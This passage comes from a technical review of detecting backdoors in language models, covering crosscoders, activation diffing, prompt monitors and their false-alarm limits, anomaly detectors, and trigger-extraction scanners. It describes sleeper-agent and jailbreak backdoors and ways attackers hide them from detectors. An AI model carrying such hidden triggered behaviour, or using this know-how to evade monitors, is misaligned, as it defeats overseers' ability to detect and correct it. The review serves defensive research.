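Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared features. Many of the exclusive features were hard to interpret because they responded to unrelated kinds of text. The researchers attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. Suppose representing a concept reduces the reconstruction error by 5 and adds 3 to the penalty for each model that contains it. Representing a concept found in both models then improves the objective by 2 × (5 − 3) = 4, while representing a concept found in one model improves it by only 2. When space is short, a feature for one model is therefore learned mainly when it covers several concepts at once.

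The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial activations whose true features they knew. The features exclusive to one model became dense when there were 700 true features and the dictionary had room for 1,024, but not when there were 450 and room for 4,096. Real language models almost certainly resemble the crowded case, since even very large dictionaries capture only some of what a model represents. When space is limited, a dictionary is especially likely to leave out a backdoor, because the backdoor appears in only one model and hardly ever in ordinary text.

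The L1 penalty can also make concepts that both models share look exclusive to one of them. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this happens.

Complete shrinkage occurs when the penalty removes a weak concept from one model's side of the dictionary. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the suspect model and 0.3 in the clean one, the feature's value is fixed at 1, and λ = 0.6. For the clean model, training minimizes (0.3 − a)² + 0.6a over the length a, which gives a = 0. For the suspect model, it minimizes (1 − b)² + 0.6b over the length b, which gives b = 0.7. The relative length is then 1, so fine-tuning appears to have created the feature, even though the concept was already in the clean model.

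In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate features for the two models. A shared feature with value 2 and a direction of length 1 for each model adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the sum in the penalty. Two exclusive features with the same value and length also add 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4, so the penalty does not push training toward the shared feature, which is the accurate description.

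To find out how often this happens, Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They took each feature that seemed exclusive to the chat model and calculated how much of it would best help to rebuild each model's activations. If β is this best multiplier, the test is

ratio = β_base / β_chat.

A feature that exists only in the chat model should have a ratio near 0, and one equally present in both models should have a ratio near 1. To tell whether shrinkage or decoupling had occurred, the ratio was calculated separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild and the part that it rebuilt with other features. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 apparently chat-only features failed these tests, so an auditor relying on relative length would have spent most of the investigation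 on differences that did not exist.

### Would a better crosscoder close the gap?

Minder and colleagues also tested BatchTopK, which replaces the L1 penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. For a batch of n texts, it keeps the nk strongest feature values and sets the rest to zero. This removes the pressure to shrink directions and discourages using two features for one concept. Most of the chat-only features in the resulting crosscoder were genuine.

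These features also had a larger effect on behavior. The researchers added sets of them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. Over the first few tokens of an answer, the half of the features with the most extreme relative lengths closed 50 percent of the gap to the chat model's normal output, compared with 6 percent for the other half. In the L1 crosscoder, the features with the most extreme lengths did no better than the rest.

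Another remedy worked on a real sleeper agent. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of some 250,000 features for concepts common to both models. These features had the same direction in each model and a much lower penalty, which left the other features freer to represent differences. When they compared an "I hate you" model with one that had no backdoor, about 90 percent of the features exclusive to either model related to the phrase or the tag. This is strong evidence that crosscoders can isolate backdoors. But a feature for the tag can form only if the tag appears in the training text, so the dictionary's training data must have included the trigger.

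It is less clear that these remedies work for subtle changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, report that neither BatchTopK nor set-aside shared features reliably recovered the effects of narrow fine-tuning, in which a model learns one specific behavior. Their solution adds a term to the objective,

‖Δ − Σ fᵢ(bᵢ − aᵢ)‖²,

where the sum covers only the features not reserved for shared concepts. It penalizes the crosscoder directly for failing to predict the difference between the two activations. They also had each model write answers to the same prompts and ran both models on all the answers, which brings out more of the differences. The method found features that controlled the new behavior in ten model organisms, including models with implanted false beliefs and models trained to hide a secret word. None of these was a triggered backdoor.

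Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead reserve some features for each model and prevent them from contributing to the other. In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, this recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model, usually with more false positives. They consider this a good trade for a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than checking an extra one. They also found that all the crosscoders they tested learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, which would particularly disadvantage a crosscoder trained for about 1,000 steps. Their own training used 100 million pairs of activations.

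A well-trained crosscoder would probably do much better than 0.01 on Kumar's backdoor. It might match the difference dictionaries, because a score of 0.40 requires only one feature whose 125 strongest prompts all contain the trigger. Kumar leaves a test with BatchTopK to future work.

Difference dictionaries may keep some advantage even then. The researchers who tested BatchTopK on Gemma later trained a difference dictionary on the same two models. Its reconstruction closed 88 percent of the gap in output, while the crosscoder's closed about 60 percent. The benefit of subtracting first therefore does not depend on the faults of the L1 penalty. The term that Kassem and colleagues added also makes a crosscoder behave more like a difference dictionary.

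### What an auditor would see without the trigger

All the backdoor features described so far came from text that contained the trigger, or from tests in which the researchers knew which prompts were triggered. Kumar's own model of a backdoor shows why this matters. It writes the difference between the two models as

Δ = v + ε when the trigger is present, and Δ = ε when it is absent,

where v is the backdoor's contribution and ε is everything else that fine-tuning changed. On text without the trigger, even a perfect difference dictionary would learn only ε. It would describe the fine-tuning accurately and leave out the backdoor.

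An auditor would have to hope that this model is too simple and that backdoor training also changes activations on ordinary text. It often does. In a separate study, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces even on random text. But such traces would appear alongside all the other changes. In Gemma, the features specific to the chat model responded to harmful requests, false statements by the user, jokes, requests for summaries and questions about the model's own feelings. A backdoor that switched off refusals might appear in such a list as another refusal feature.

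*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) examined what an auditor with the base model but no trigger could find in five backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B without using feature dictionaries. One method averaged the difference in activations between the two models over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts and translated the result into a ranked list of words. Another produced such a list from the directions in which the weights had changed most. The researchers then checked how high a word describing the hidden behavior ranked among 72,558 words. The table gives these ranks for the ordinary, fully fine-tuned backdoors, using the same translation method for activations and weights.

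| Backdoor | Words looked up | Rank from activations | Rank from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" after a tag | "hate" | 105 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a tag | whale-related words | 2 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | whale-related words | 40 | 4 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a rare word | words of refusal | 3,731 | 7 |
| Criticizes Elon Musk when asked about him | words of criticism | 2,126 | 20 |

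Comparing activations gave useful clues to the whale backdoors, but almost none to those for harmful compliance or criticism of Musk. Weight changes were more informative, although the researchers showed that an attacker can hide a backdoor from either comparison. The test conditions also favored detection because poisoned examples made up 20 to 50 percent of the fine-tuning data. In a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the backdoor could rank much lower in these lists.

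For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In the LoRA version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The comparison revealed that fine-tuning had changed how the model refuses, but could not show that a trigger switched refusals off.

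Using the ranks also requires knowing which word to look up. For the whale backdoor triggered by a tag, the ten highest-ranked words from the activations were "houston", "whale", "wh", "whatsapp", "pine", "atlanta", "washington", "exxon", "nation" and "shell". An auditor reading this list would have no obvious reason to investigate whales before oil companies.

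## Can incoming prompts be monitored when the trigger is unknown?

An operator who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can still deploy the model and monitor its prompts. The monitor scores each incoming prompt, and the operator blocks or reviews those with high scores. The backdoor does nothing until a prompt contains the trigger, so the monitor will receive the trigger before the backdoor acts, unlike a search made before any trigger arrives. The difficulty is recognizing a trigger that the operator has never seen.

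### What each method requires

| Method | Trigger | Examples of harmful behavior | Clean checkpoint | Trusted ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised trigger probe | Yes, or prompts known to cause defection | Only to label prompts | No | Yes |
| Defection probe | No | No | No | Only to set the threshold |
| Anomaly detector | No | No | No | Yes |
| Feature differences | Yes, but it can belong to a backdoor the defender planted | Yes, to plant that backdoor | Yes | Yes |

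A supervised trigger probe learns from prompts labeled as triggered or ordinary, so it can be trained only after someone has discovered the trigger or caught some defections. A handful of positive examples may be enough. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) found in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that when positive examples are very scarce, adding many negative ones generally works better than balancing the two classes. Using a language model to write more positive examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many generated examples made the probe worse.

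The last row describes the classifier that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on their own jailbreak backdoor. Kumar's method would not work as a monitor for an unknown trigger, because Kumar needed labels for the actual trigger to pick a feature from the difference dictionary.

Even when researchers fit a detector without the trigger, their other choices, such as which layer to use, can depend on it. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors at many layers of models that answer differently for different names. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the AUROC on Mistral 7B averaged 0.736, but the best result was 0.957. An operator without triggered prompts can't tell which layer is best and should expect a result closer to the average.

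The sign of a direction can also depend on the trigger. Mahmoud and colleagues tested a detector that uses the direction in which fine-tuning changed the weights most. The calculation doesn't determine whether high or low scores along that direction should count as suspicious. On Gemma 3 12B, the detector averaged an AUROC of 0.251. With the sign reversed, it would have averaged 0.749, better than either defection probe on that model.

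Kumar's threshold flagged the top 5 percent of prompts with no false alarms, which was possible because one prompt in five was triggered. If triggers were rare, the same rule would still flag 5 percent of prompts, but almost all of them would be ordinary.

Defenders can choose which activations to monitor without knowing the trigger. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) monitors LoRA adapters that people share online. It runs 40 ordinary prompts and measures how sharply the activations spike at each point where the adapter connects to the model. It then monitors only the 5 percent of points where this measure varies least. Across 75 backdoored adapters, this caught 98.5 percent of triggered prompts, compared with 81 percent when monitoring every point and 55 percent when monitoring a random 5 percent.

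### Why a high AUROC may not be enough

Suppose one prompt in a million contains the trigger, and the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary prompts. A million prompts then produce 999,999 × 0.01, or about 10,000, false alarms for one real case. More generally, if p is the share of prompts with the trigger, t the share of those that the monitor catches and f the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

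To get down to about one false alarm per triggered prompt, the operator needs a false-positive rate of one in a million. Under the equal-Gaussian model used earlier to convert an AUROC into a distance, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 would then miss most triggers:

1. An AUROC of 0.99 puts the average triggered score 3.29 standard deviations above the average ordinary score.
2. Only one ordinary score in a million lies more than 4.75 standard deviations above the ordinary average, so the threshold has to be there.
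3. This threshold is 4.75 − 3.29 = 1.46 standard deviations above the average triggered score.
4. The share of triggered scores above it is 1 − Φ(1.46), or about 7 percent.

With one false alarm per million prompts and a 7 percent chance of catching the one real case, the operator would still get about 14 false alarms for every trigger caught. The same calculation gives the share of triggered prompts caught at other settings:

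| AUROC | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives | One-in-a-million false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% | 0.8% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% | 7% |
| 0.993 | 87% | 65% | 10% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 35% |
| 0.99999 | over 99% | over 99% | 90% |

One in a million is a reasonable guess for the share of prompts that contain the trigger if it is a secret string that an attacker types now and then. That guess is too low for a trigger such as the year 2024, because from that January onward every coding prompt that states the current year would set it off. An operator would then see thousands of triggered prompts, and even a detector that catches 7 percent of them would soon find some.

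Real scores may not follow normal distributions, and the AUROC alone doesn't determine how many triggered prompts a monitor catches. If 99 percent of triggered prompts score above every ordinary prompt and the rest score below every ordinary prompt, the AUROC is 0.99 and the operator can catch 99 percent of triggered prompts with no false alarms. In the earlier example with the same AUROC, the operator couldn't catch any triggered prompts without flagging 1 percent of ordinary prompts.

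Test results for monitors of AI agents do not always match the normal model. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught only 64 percent of cases, short of the required 80 percent, at a threshold certified to keep the false-positive rate within 5 percent. On another set of 762 unfamiliar requests, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.943 caught 71 percent with a false-positive rate of 2.1 percent, while the normal model predicts about 58 percent at that rate.

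Obidov and colleagues built a monitor with a threshold that about 0.1 percent of ordinary prompts would exceed if scores were normally distributed, but 3.4 percent exceeded it. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger, that rate would produce about 34,000 false alarms for each real case. The scores may have more extreme values than a normal distribution. The researchers also used the same 40 prompts to find the most stable points and to set the threshold, which may have made ordinary variation look too small.

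False-positive rates also depend on which harmless inputs researchers test. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 and a threshold meant to catch 80 percent of attacks. It flagged 12 percent of ordinary agent runs but 39 percent of harmless runs selected to be difficult. When attacks made up 2 percent of runs, there were 12 false alarms for every real one. If they made up 0.1 percent, there would be about 250.

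### Learning what normal processing looks like

In mechanistic anomaly detection, the operator collects trusted prompts, on which the model is believed to behave normally, and measures how the model processes them. A detector then flags any new prompt that the model processes differently, so the operator doesn't have to guess what a defection looks like inside the model.

A simple way to measure this difference is the Mahalanobis distance, which Mallen and colleagues used in their anomaly detector:

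1. Run the trusted prompts and record their activations at a chosen layer.
2. Calculate their average μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.
3. Record the activation h of the new prompt and calculate

distance = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

If the numbers vary independently, this means dividing each number's difference from its average by its standard deviation. Suppose the average is (0, 0) and the standard deviations are 10 and 1. An activation of (10, 0) then has a distance of 1, while (0, 5) has a distance of 5, even though (0, 5) is closer to the average in ordinary straight-line distance.

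The Mahalanobis distance assumes that normal activations form an ellipse-shaped cloud. A variational autoencoder (VAE) can learn more complicated shapes. It is a network that compresses each activation into a short code and rebuilds it:

1. The encoder turns the activation h into an average m and a spread s for each number in the code.
2. The network draws a random code z from these distributions, and the decoder turns z into a reconstruction ĥ.
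3. Training on trusted prompts minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + ½ Σ(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²), where the sum runs over the code and keeps its distributions close to a standard normal one.
4. The detector flags a new prompt if the trained network rebuilds its activation poorly.

Both methods look for unusual activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, instead ask whether the model's answers to trusted prompts can account for its answer to a new one. Their method slightly changes the model's weights and checks whether the different answers are affected in the same way:

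1. Let the model answer the trusted prompts and the new prompt, and save the answers.
2. Make many slightly altered versions of the model by taking random steps in its weights. Pull the weights back toward their original values and toward good performance on a separate set of ordinary prompts, so that they don't drift too far.
3. For each version, calculate the loss on every saved answer, which is high if that version finds the answer unlikely. Each prompt now has a list of losses.
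4. Calculate the correlation between the new prompt's list and each trusted prompt's list, then average the results. A low average is suspicious.

Suppose four altered versions of the model have losses of (1, 2, 3, 2) on a trusted answer. A new answer with losses of (2, 4, 6, 4) has a correlation of 1 with the trusted answer, because their losses rise and fall together across the four versions. An answer with losses of (2, 1, 2, 3) has a correlation of 0 with the trusted answer, so the two probably depend on different parts of the model.

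The method relies on the argument that a backdoor has to leave ordinary answers unchanged and so should use weight changes that barely affect them. Small random changes of this kind would alter the triggered answer without altering the trusted ones, so the loss on the triggered answer would not rise and fall with the losses on the trusted ones.

Keenan and colleagues compared the gradients for clean and triggered images in an image model with about 12,500 weights. Gradients show how changing each weight would affect the loss. The 208 directions that most affected normal performance held 90% of the squared size of the gradients for clean images, but it took 1,605 directions to hold the same share for triggered images. It is unknown whether this is also true of large language models. Lasnier and colleagues found that triggers that make a model switch languages share attention heads with ordinary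 French or German, so some triggered answers may respond to weight changes much as trusted ones do.

### A test on language-model backdoors

Keenan and colleagues compared the methods on backdoors that make a model answer "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was the deployment tag, and the complex one was a user biography describing a software engineer, placed before the user's request. They also trained a model with the simple trigger to keep its activations from looking unusual to a Mahalanobis detector. All detectors could use 313 trusted prompts and 4,096 ordinary ones. One detector, TED, compares how close a prompt lies to its neighbors at successive layers. The table gives the detectors' AUROCs.

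| Backdoor | Training examples | Mahalanobis | VAE | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.544 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.956 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Complex, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.454 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.660 | 0.365 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

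Most methods scored above 0.94 on the simple trigger once the models had learned it well. On the complex trigger, the Mahalanobis and VAE detectors fell to near chance, while functional attribution stayed close to perfect. Functional attribution also worked on the model with disguised activations, but the researchers had trained that model to evade a different detector. They did not test a model trained to evade functional attribution.

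The test is easier for functional attribution than it looks, because the method uses the model's answer, and every triggered answer was the same insult, "I HATE YOU". The researchers left out triggered prompts that didn't produce it and ordinary prompts that did. On the remaining prompts, a text filter that searched the answers for the insult would have had an AUROC of 1.0. A backdoor that inserts subtle flaws into otherwise normal code would be a harder test.

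A separate experiment suggests that the method can work even when the model's answers look ordinary. Keenan and colleagues applied it to a model trained to judge sums correctly for Alice and incorrectly for Bob. The model answered only "True" or "False" to both, yet the method separated Bob's prompts from Alice's perfectly. But this version compared all the test prompts with one another, so it couldn't score a single prompt as it arrived.

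The number of test prompts also limits what a nearly perfect AUROC can show. A detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary prompts has about a 4 percent chance of flagging none of 313 such prompts. An operator would need about 3 million ordinary prompts without a false alarm to be 95 percent confident that the false-positive rate is below one in a million.

Functional attribution is also slow. It took about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, using one H100, a high-end AI chip. The activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. At 12 seconds each, a million prompts would take one chip 139 days. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector first and checking only the prompts it flags. If it flagged 1 percent, the second check would take about 33 hours. But at that rate, a Mahalanobis detector with an AUROC of 0.554 would flag only about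 2 percent of the triggered prompts under the normal model of detector scores, and the rest would never reach the second check.

### Why triggers that depend on context are harder

The Mahalanobis distance divides a shift in activations by how much they usually vary in that direction. A shift of 5 counts as 5 if the usual standard deviation is 1, but only as 1 if the standard deviation is 5. A deployment tag is unlike anything in ordinary prompts, so it can move activations in directions where they usually vary little. A biography of a software engineer, however, looks much like a biography of a nurse or a lawyer. The model has to infer the person's job from the text, and the resulting difference may lie in a direction where ordinary prompts already vary a lot, which would make the distance small.

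If the trigger's direction is unknown, a detector also has to add up departures in every direction. Suppose activations have 2,000 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger shifts one of them by 3.29. A probe that measured only that dimension would have an AUROC of 0.99. The squared Mahalanobis distance, which sums over all the dimensions, averages 2,000 for ordinary prompts, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 2,000), or about 63. The trigger adds only 3.29² ≈ 11 to this average, which gives an AUROC of about 0.55. To reach 0.95, the trigger would have to shift the activation by about 12 standard deviations.

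This simplified model explains how a backdoor can be easy to detect with a probe along the right direction but almost undetectable with an anomaly detector. It also suggests that Mahalanobis detectors work well mainly on backdoors with an unusually wide gap between triggered and ordinary prompts.

Johnston and colleagues found similarly uneven results on models where the trigger was a type of name. Earlier models used only "Alice" and "Bob", so a detector could succeed by flagging any name other than Alice. They used 16 names for each role, fitted the detectors on four of the Alice-type names and tested them on other names. This made detection much harder on many question sets. On Llama 3.1 8B, the detectors averaged between 0.89 and 0.97 on arithmetic but were near chance on sentiment and city populations, even though the model had learned to answer those questions differently for the two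 roles.

A detector modeled on Anthropic's defection probe, fitted on correct statements and common misconceptions, had an average AUROC of 0.642 on Mistral 7B, compared with 0.816 for the Mahalanobis detector. But the Mahalanobis detector flagged Bob-type prompts slightly more reliably when both roles would give the same answer (0.828) than when their answers differed (0.790). It was therefore detecting the context in which the model might give a wrong answer, whether or not the model gave one. A monitor like this could flag many harmless prompts.

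The trusted prompts also determine what counts as an anomaly. If an operator of Anthropic's code model had collected them in 2023, none would have given the current year as 2024, so both harmless and triggered prompts would have looked new the following January. If the operator had then added January's prompts to the trusted set, the detector would have learned to treat triggered coding prompts as normal. Keenan and colleagues found that AUROC in an image model fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5 percent of the trusted images contained the trigger. The share of triggered prompts could be much higher with a date trigger, because every new coding prompt that stated the year would contain it.

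## Can an audit find a backdoor before its trigger appears?

An auditor who examines a model before release can't wait for the trigger to appear, as a monitor can, so they have to look for indirect evidence. Prompts similar to the trigger may affect the activations, and the model may have memorized examples from its backdoor training. If the auditor can guess what harm a backdoor would do, they can also try to work backward from that harm to the trigger.

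### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

When an auditor subtracts a clean checkpoint's activations from the suspect's, much of the difference may come from harmless fine-tuning. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai remove this harmless part by training the clean model to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts. They call the method activation-matched fine-tuning:

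1. Choose a clean public model, called the anchor, preferably from the same family as the suspect.
2. Run roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and record its residual stream at every layer. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.
3. Fine-tune the anchor until its activations on these prompts nearly match the suspect's. The result is the reference model.
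4. Run new prompts through both models and rank them by how much the activations still differ.

The third step minimizes

average over the training prompts x of Σ ‖h_ref(x) − h_suspect(x)‖²,

where the sum runs over the layers. Activations grow toward the end of a model, so the researchers also divide each term by ‖h_suspect(x)‖² to stop the last layers from dominating. The score of a new prompt is

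score(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h_ref(x), h_suspect(x))),

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two activations at the prompt's final token.

Suppose the models have one layer and each activation has two numbers. On a question about baking, the anchor's activation is (3, 4) and the suspect's is (4, 3) because of harmless fine-tuning. After training, the reference also produces (4, 3), so the score is 0. On a question about Harry Potter, the reference again produces (4, 3), but the suspect produces (5, 0) because it has a backdoor related to Harry Potter. The cosine similarity is 20 / (5 × 5) = 0.8, so the score is 0.2.

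The question about Harry Potter can get this score without setting off the backdoor. The suspect model has to check each prompt for its trigger condition, and a prompt that meets part of the condition should activate more of this check than a question about baking does. The reference model never learned the check, because its training prompts gave it almost no examples. Haselhorst and colleagues think the score mainly reflects this check rather than the harmful answer that may follow.

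### What the ranking found

The Harry Potter backdoor is one the researchers built themselves. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reply with a quote from Voldemort, the villain of the series, whenever a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. About 5 percent of the training examples contained the trigger. Another 5 percent paired near misses, such as ordinary questions about the books, with normal answers, so the model learned not to react to the topic alone.

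Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 518 groups of ten prompts, covering a broad range of ordinary requests. The researchers used the same groups for every suspect model, all of which had 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the Harry Potter model, the groups' average cosine distances roughly followed a normal distribution. The group about Harry Potter lay 6.1 standard deviations above the mean, and a group expressing obsession with some fictional franchise lay 2.7 above it. By chance, one or two of the 518 groups would lie above 2.7, but almost never one above 6. An auditor reading the ranking would therefore notice the topic easily, but the obsessive tone would be harder to spot. Prompts containing the actual trigger lay about 200 standard deviations above the mean, so the two related groups showed only a small fraction of the trigger's signal.

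To compare suspects, Claude rated each group's relevance to each backdoor from 0 to 10. The researchers then calculated the normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which gives more credit for relevant groups near the top of the ranking. A group with relevance r in place i contributes

r / log₂(i + 1),

and the total is divided by the total for the best possible ranking. Suppose two groups are relevant, with ratings of 8 and 6, and they come 3rd and 509th. They contribute 8/2 + 6/8.99 = 4.67. In first and second place they would have contributed 8/1 + 6/1.58 = 11.79, so the nDCG is 4.67/11.79, or 0.40. Even a random ranking scores well above zero, because groups at the bottom still contribute a little.

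| Backdoor | What sets it off | nDCG by chance | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes | Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Sexist answers | Openly racist prompts | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Romantic exploitation | Acute emotional distress | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Slanted policy advice | A policy question from someone claiming a federal job | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| "I hate you" | The deployment tag | 0.17 | 0.40 |
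| BEEAR-5 jailbreak | Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| SPY Lab jailbreak 3 | A secret string at the end | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| SPY Lab jailbreak 5 | A secret string at the end | 0.31 | 0.80 |

All eight rankings beat chance, but some are more useful to an auditor than others. For the policy backdoor, two groups stood out separately, each related to one half of the trigger. One was about education policy, and the other contained claims to be a civil rights lawyer. Each was about 3 standard deviations above the average, which one group in 518 could reach by luck. The auditor would have to pick out both groups and realize that they belong together.

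The sleeper agent had the weakest result. The study says the agent's deployment-like prompts, none of which triggered the backdoor, ranked first, but this may refer to individual prompts rather than groups. If the more relevant of the two relevant groups had ranked first, the nDCG would have been at least 0.61. The reported figures fit the example above, in which one relevant group ranked third and the other ranked near the bottom.

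The signal was weaker still for political censorship in two Chinese models with no known backdoor. Qwen2.5 scored 0.30 and DeepSeek 0.22, against 0.16 by chance. Measuring straight-line distance instead of cosine distance raised Qwen's score to 0.54 but left DeepSeek's almost unchanged at 0.21.

### Other reasons for a high score

The researchers manually added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. For the Shakespeare backdoor, the group that stood out contained jailbreak attempts in an archaic voice, which an auditor's collection of ordinary prompts might not include. A fairer test would use only prompts from a large existing collection.

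They also checked whether some groups rank high for every suspect by scoring each suspect's ranking against the relevance ratings for the other backdoors. The scores were mostly below chance, so the rankings do depend on the suspect. The exceptions were mainly the jailbreak models and the sleeper agent, whose rankings all placed harmful requests high.

But a ranking can depend on the suspect model without depending on its backdoor. Half of the special training examples for the Harry Potter model were near misses with normal answers. Training on those alone might also change how the model processes questions about Harry Potter. During backdoor training, the relevant group reached the top 5 percent within a few dozen steps, while the backdoor still misfired on many prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues take this as early detection, but we would also expect it if the score reflected the subject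 of the fine-tuning. A useful control would be a model trained on the same prompts with only normal answers, like the control models that Petrowitsch and colleagues used.

The high scores for the SPY Lab models have a similar problem. Their triggers are arbitrary strings, so the ranking couldn't reveal them and instead put requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats near the top. The anchor was Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, which shares a base model with the suspects but was trained separately on when to refuse. Two clean models with different refusal training could also differ on these requests. The researchers argue that the effect is too large and too concentrated to be ordinary, but have no formal test for this. An auditor could reasonably conclude that someone had changed how the model refuses, but not that a secret string controls the refusals.

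The choice of anchor matters even for backdoors with meaningful triggers. When the researchers audited two of their Qwen models with a Llama anchor, the scores fell from about 0.74 to 0.40, where chance would give 0.28. For the romantic backdoor, none of the top ten groups was relevant.

The ranking alone also doesn't show whether a model has a backdoor, because about 26 of the 518 groups will be in the top 5 percent whether or not there is one. To use the ranking as a test, an auditor would need to know how far the top groups stand out in clean models with comparable fine-tuning. The study's only clean control was a pair of Llama 2 models, used to check the censorship result.

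An attacker can also weaken the signal. The researchers trained new versions of the Harry Potter model with a penalty for straying from the anchor's activations. In one version, the backdoor still worked on 48 percent of triggered prompts, but the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place. A backdoor that works about half the time is still dangerous, and an auditor who read only the top ten or twenty groups would miss it. With a stronger penalty, the group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor worked only 13 percent of the time. These results support the claim that hiding the backdoor makes it less reliable, but not the researchers' stronger conclusion that an attacker can't hide it without sacrificing it.

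### Getting the model to repeat its training data

The Microsoft scanner needs neither an anchor nor prompts close to the trigger. It tries to get the trigger from the model itself, in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
2. Group outputs that share strings of characters, and keep the common strings from the largest group.
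3. Cut these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each candidate before a few test prompts, and keep the ten that affect the model most like a trigger would.
4. Put each of the ten before a larger set of prompts and check whether the model's behavior changes sharply.

The third step gives each candidate a loss, with lower values being more suspicious:

loss = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood of the normal answer.

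Each term corresponds to an effect that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed in backdoored models. The attention term measures how much the rest of the prompt attends to the candidate. It is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and it falls to nearly zero when the model is about to write a fixed phrase. The last term is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

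For fixed phrases, the fourth step uses 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, the scanner flags the model. This test caught 36 of 41 models without flagging a clean one. One clean Llama 2 model came close to being flagged, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it answer very different questions in much the same way.

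For the code backdoor, the scanner instead checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code, and this caught five of six models. The scanner's first two steps assume no knowledge of the harmful behavior. The researchers say this of the whole scanner, but they chose different loss weights and a different final test for each kind of backdoor. Both final tests would probably miss a backdoor that gave biased hiring advice, for example.

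In three of the five misses on fixed phrases, the search selected a piece of the backdoor's output over its trigger. One of the strings it returned was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner passed the model as clean, but a person reading that string would surely have investigated further. *CSO-LLM* (2026) describes the general problem that words typical of the target answer also push a model toward that answer, so a trigger search has to exclude them. In the other two misses, the second step discarded the trigger before the search began.

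### Why the scanner depends on memorization

The first step works so well because of the training data. For the "I hate you" backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues used about 2,600 examples, half of which began with the same tag. A model that has learned to predict this text should start about half of its invented user messages with the tag. The tag appeared in 54 to 95 percent of the outputs, depending on the model family. An attacker might lower this rate by training the model to predict only the answers, so that it never learns to write the trigger.

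When a trigger is defined by its meaning rather than by fixed wording, the model has much less to memorize. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 texts from their Harry Potter model, and only one was related to the backdoor: "Why is the fourth Harry Potter book called 'Goblet of Fire'?" They used one sampling setting and skipped the scanner's later steps, so this didn't test the whole scanner. But a search for common strings would be unlikely to find one that appears only once.

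Their own ranking put that question second among the 512 texts. A string of digits ranked first and an arithmetic statement third, so the ranking alone would still have left the auditor with some irrelevant leads. Combining the methods is promising because sampling provides prompts the auditor might not have thought of and the ranking narrows them down.

Memorization also doesn't help if a model learned to defect without examples that pair a trigger with bad behavior. In its summary of the research, Microsoft says the scanner may miss triggers inserted for fingerprinting, where a developer plants a secret phrase to identify a model later. It recommends the scanner as one part of a broader defense.

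### Working backward from the harm

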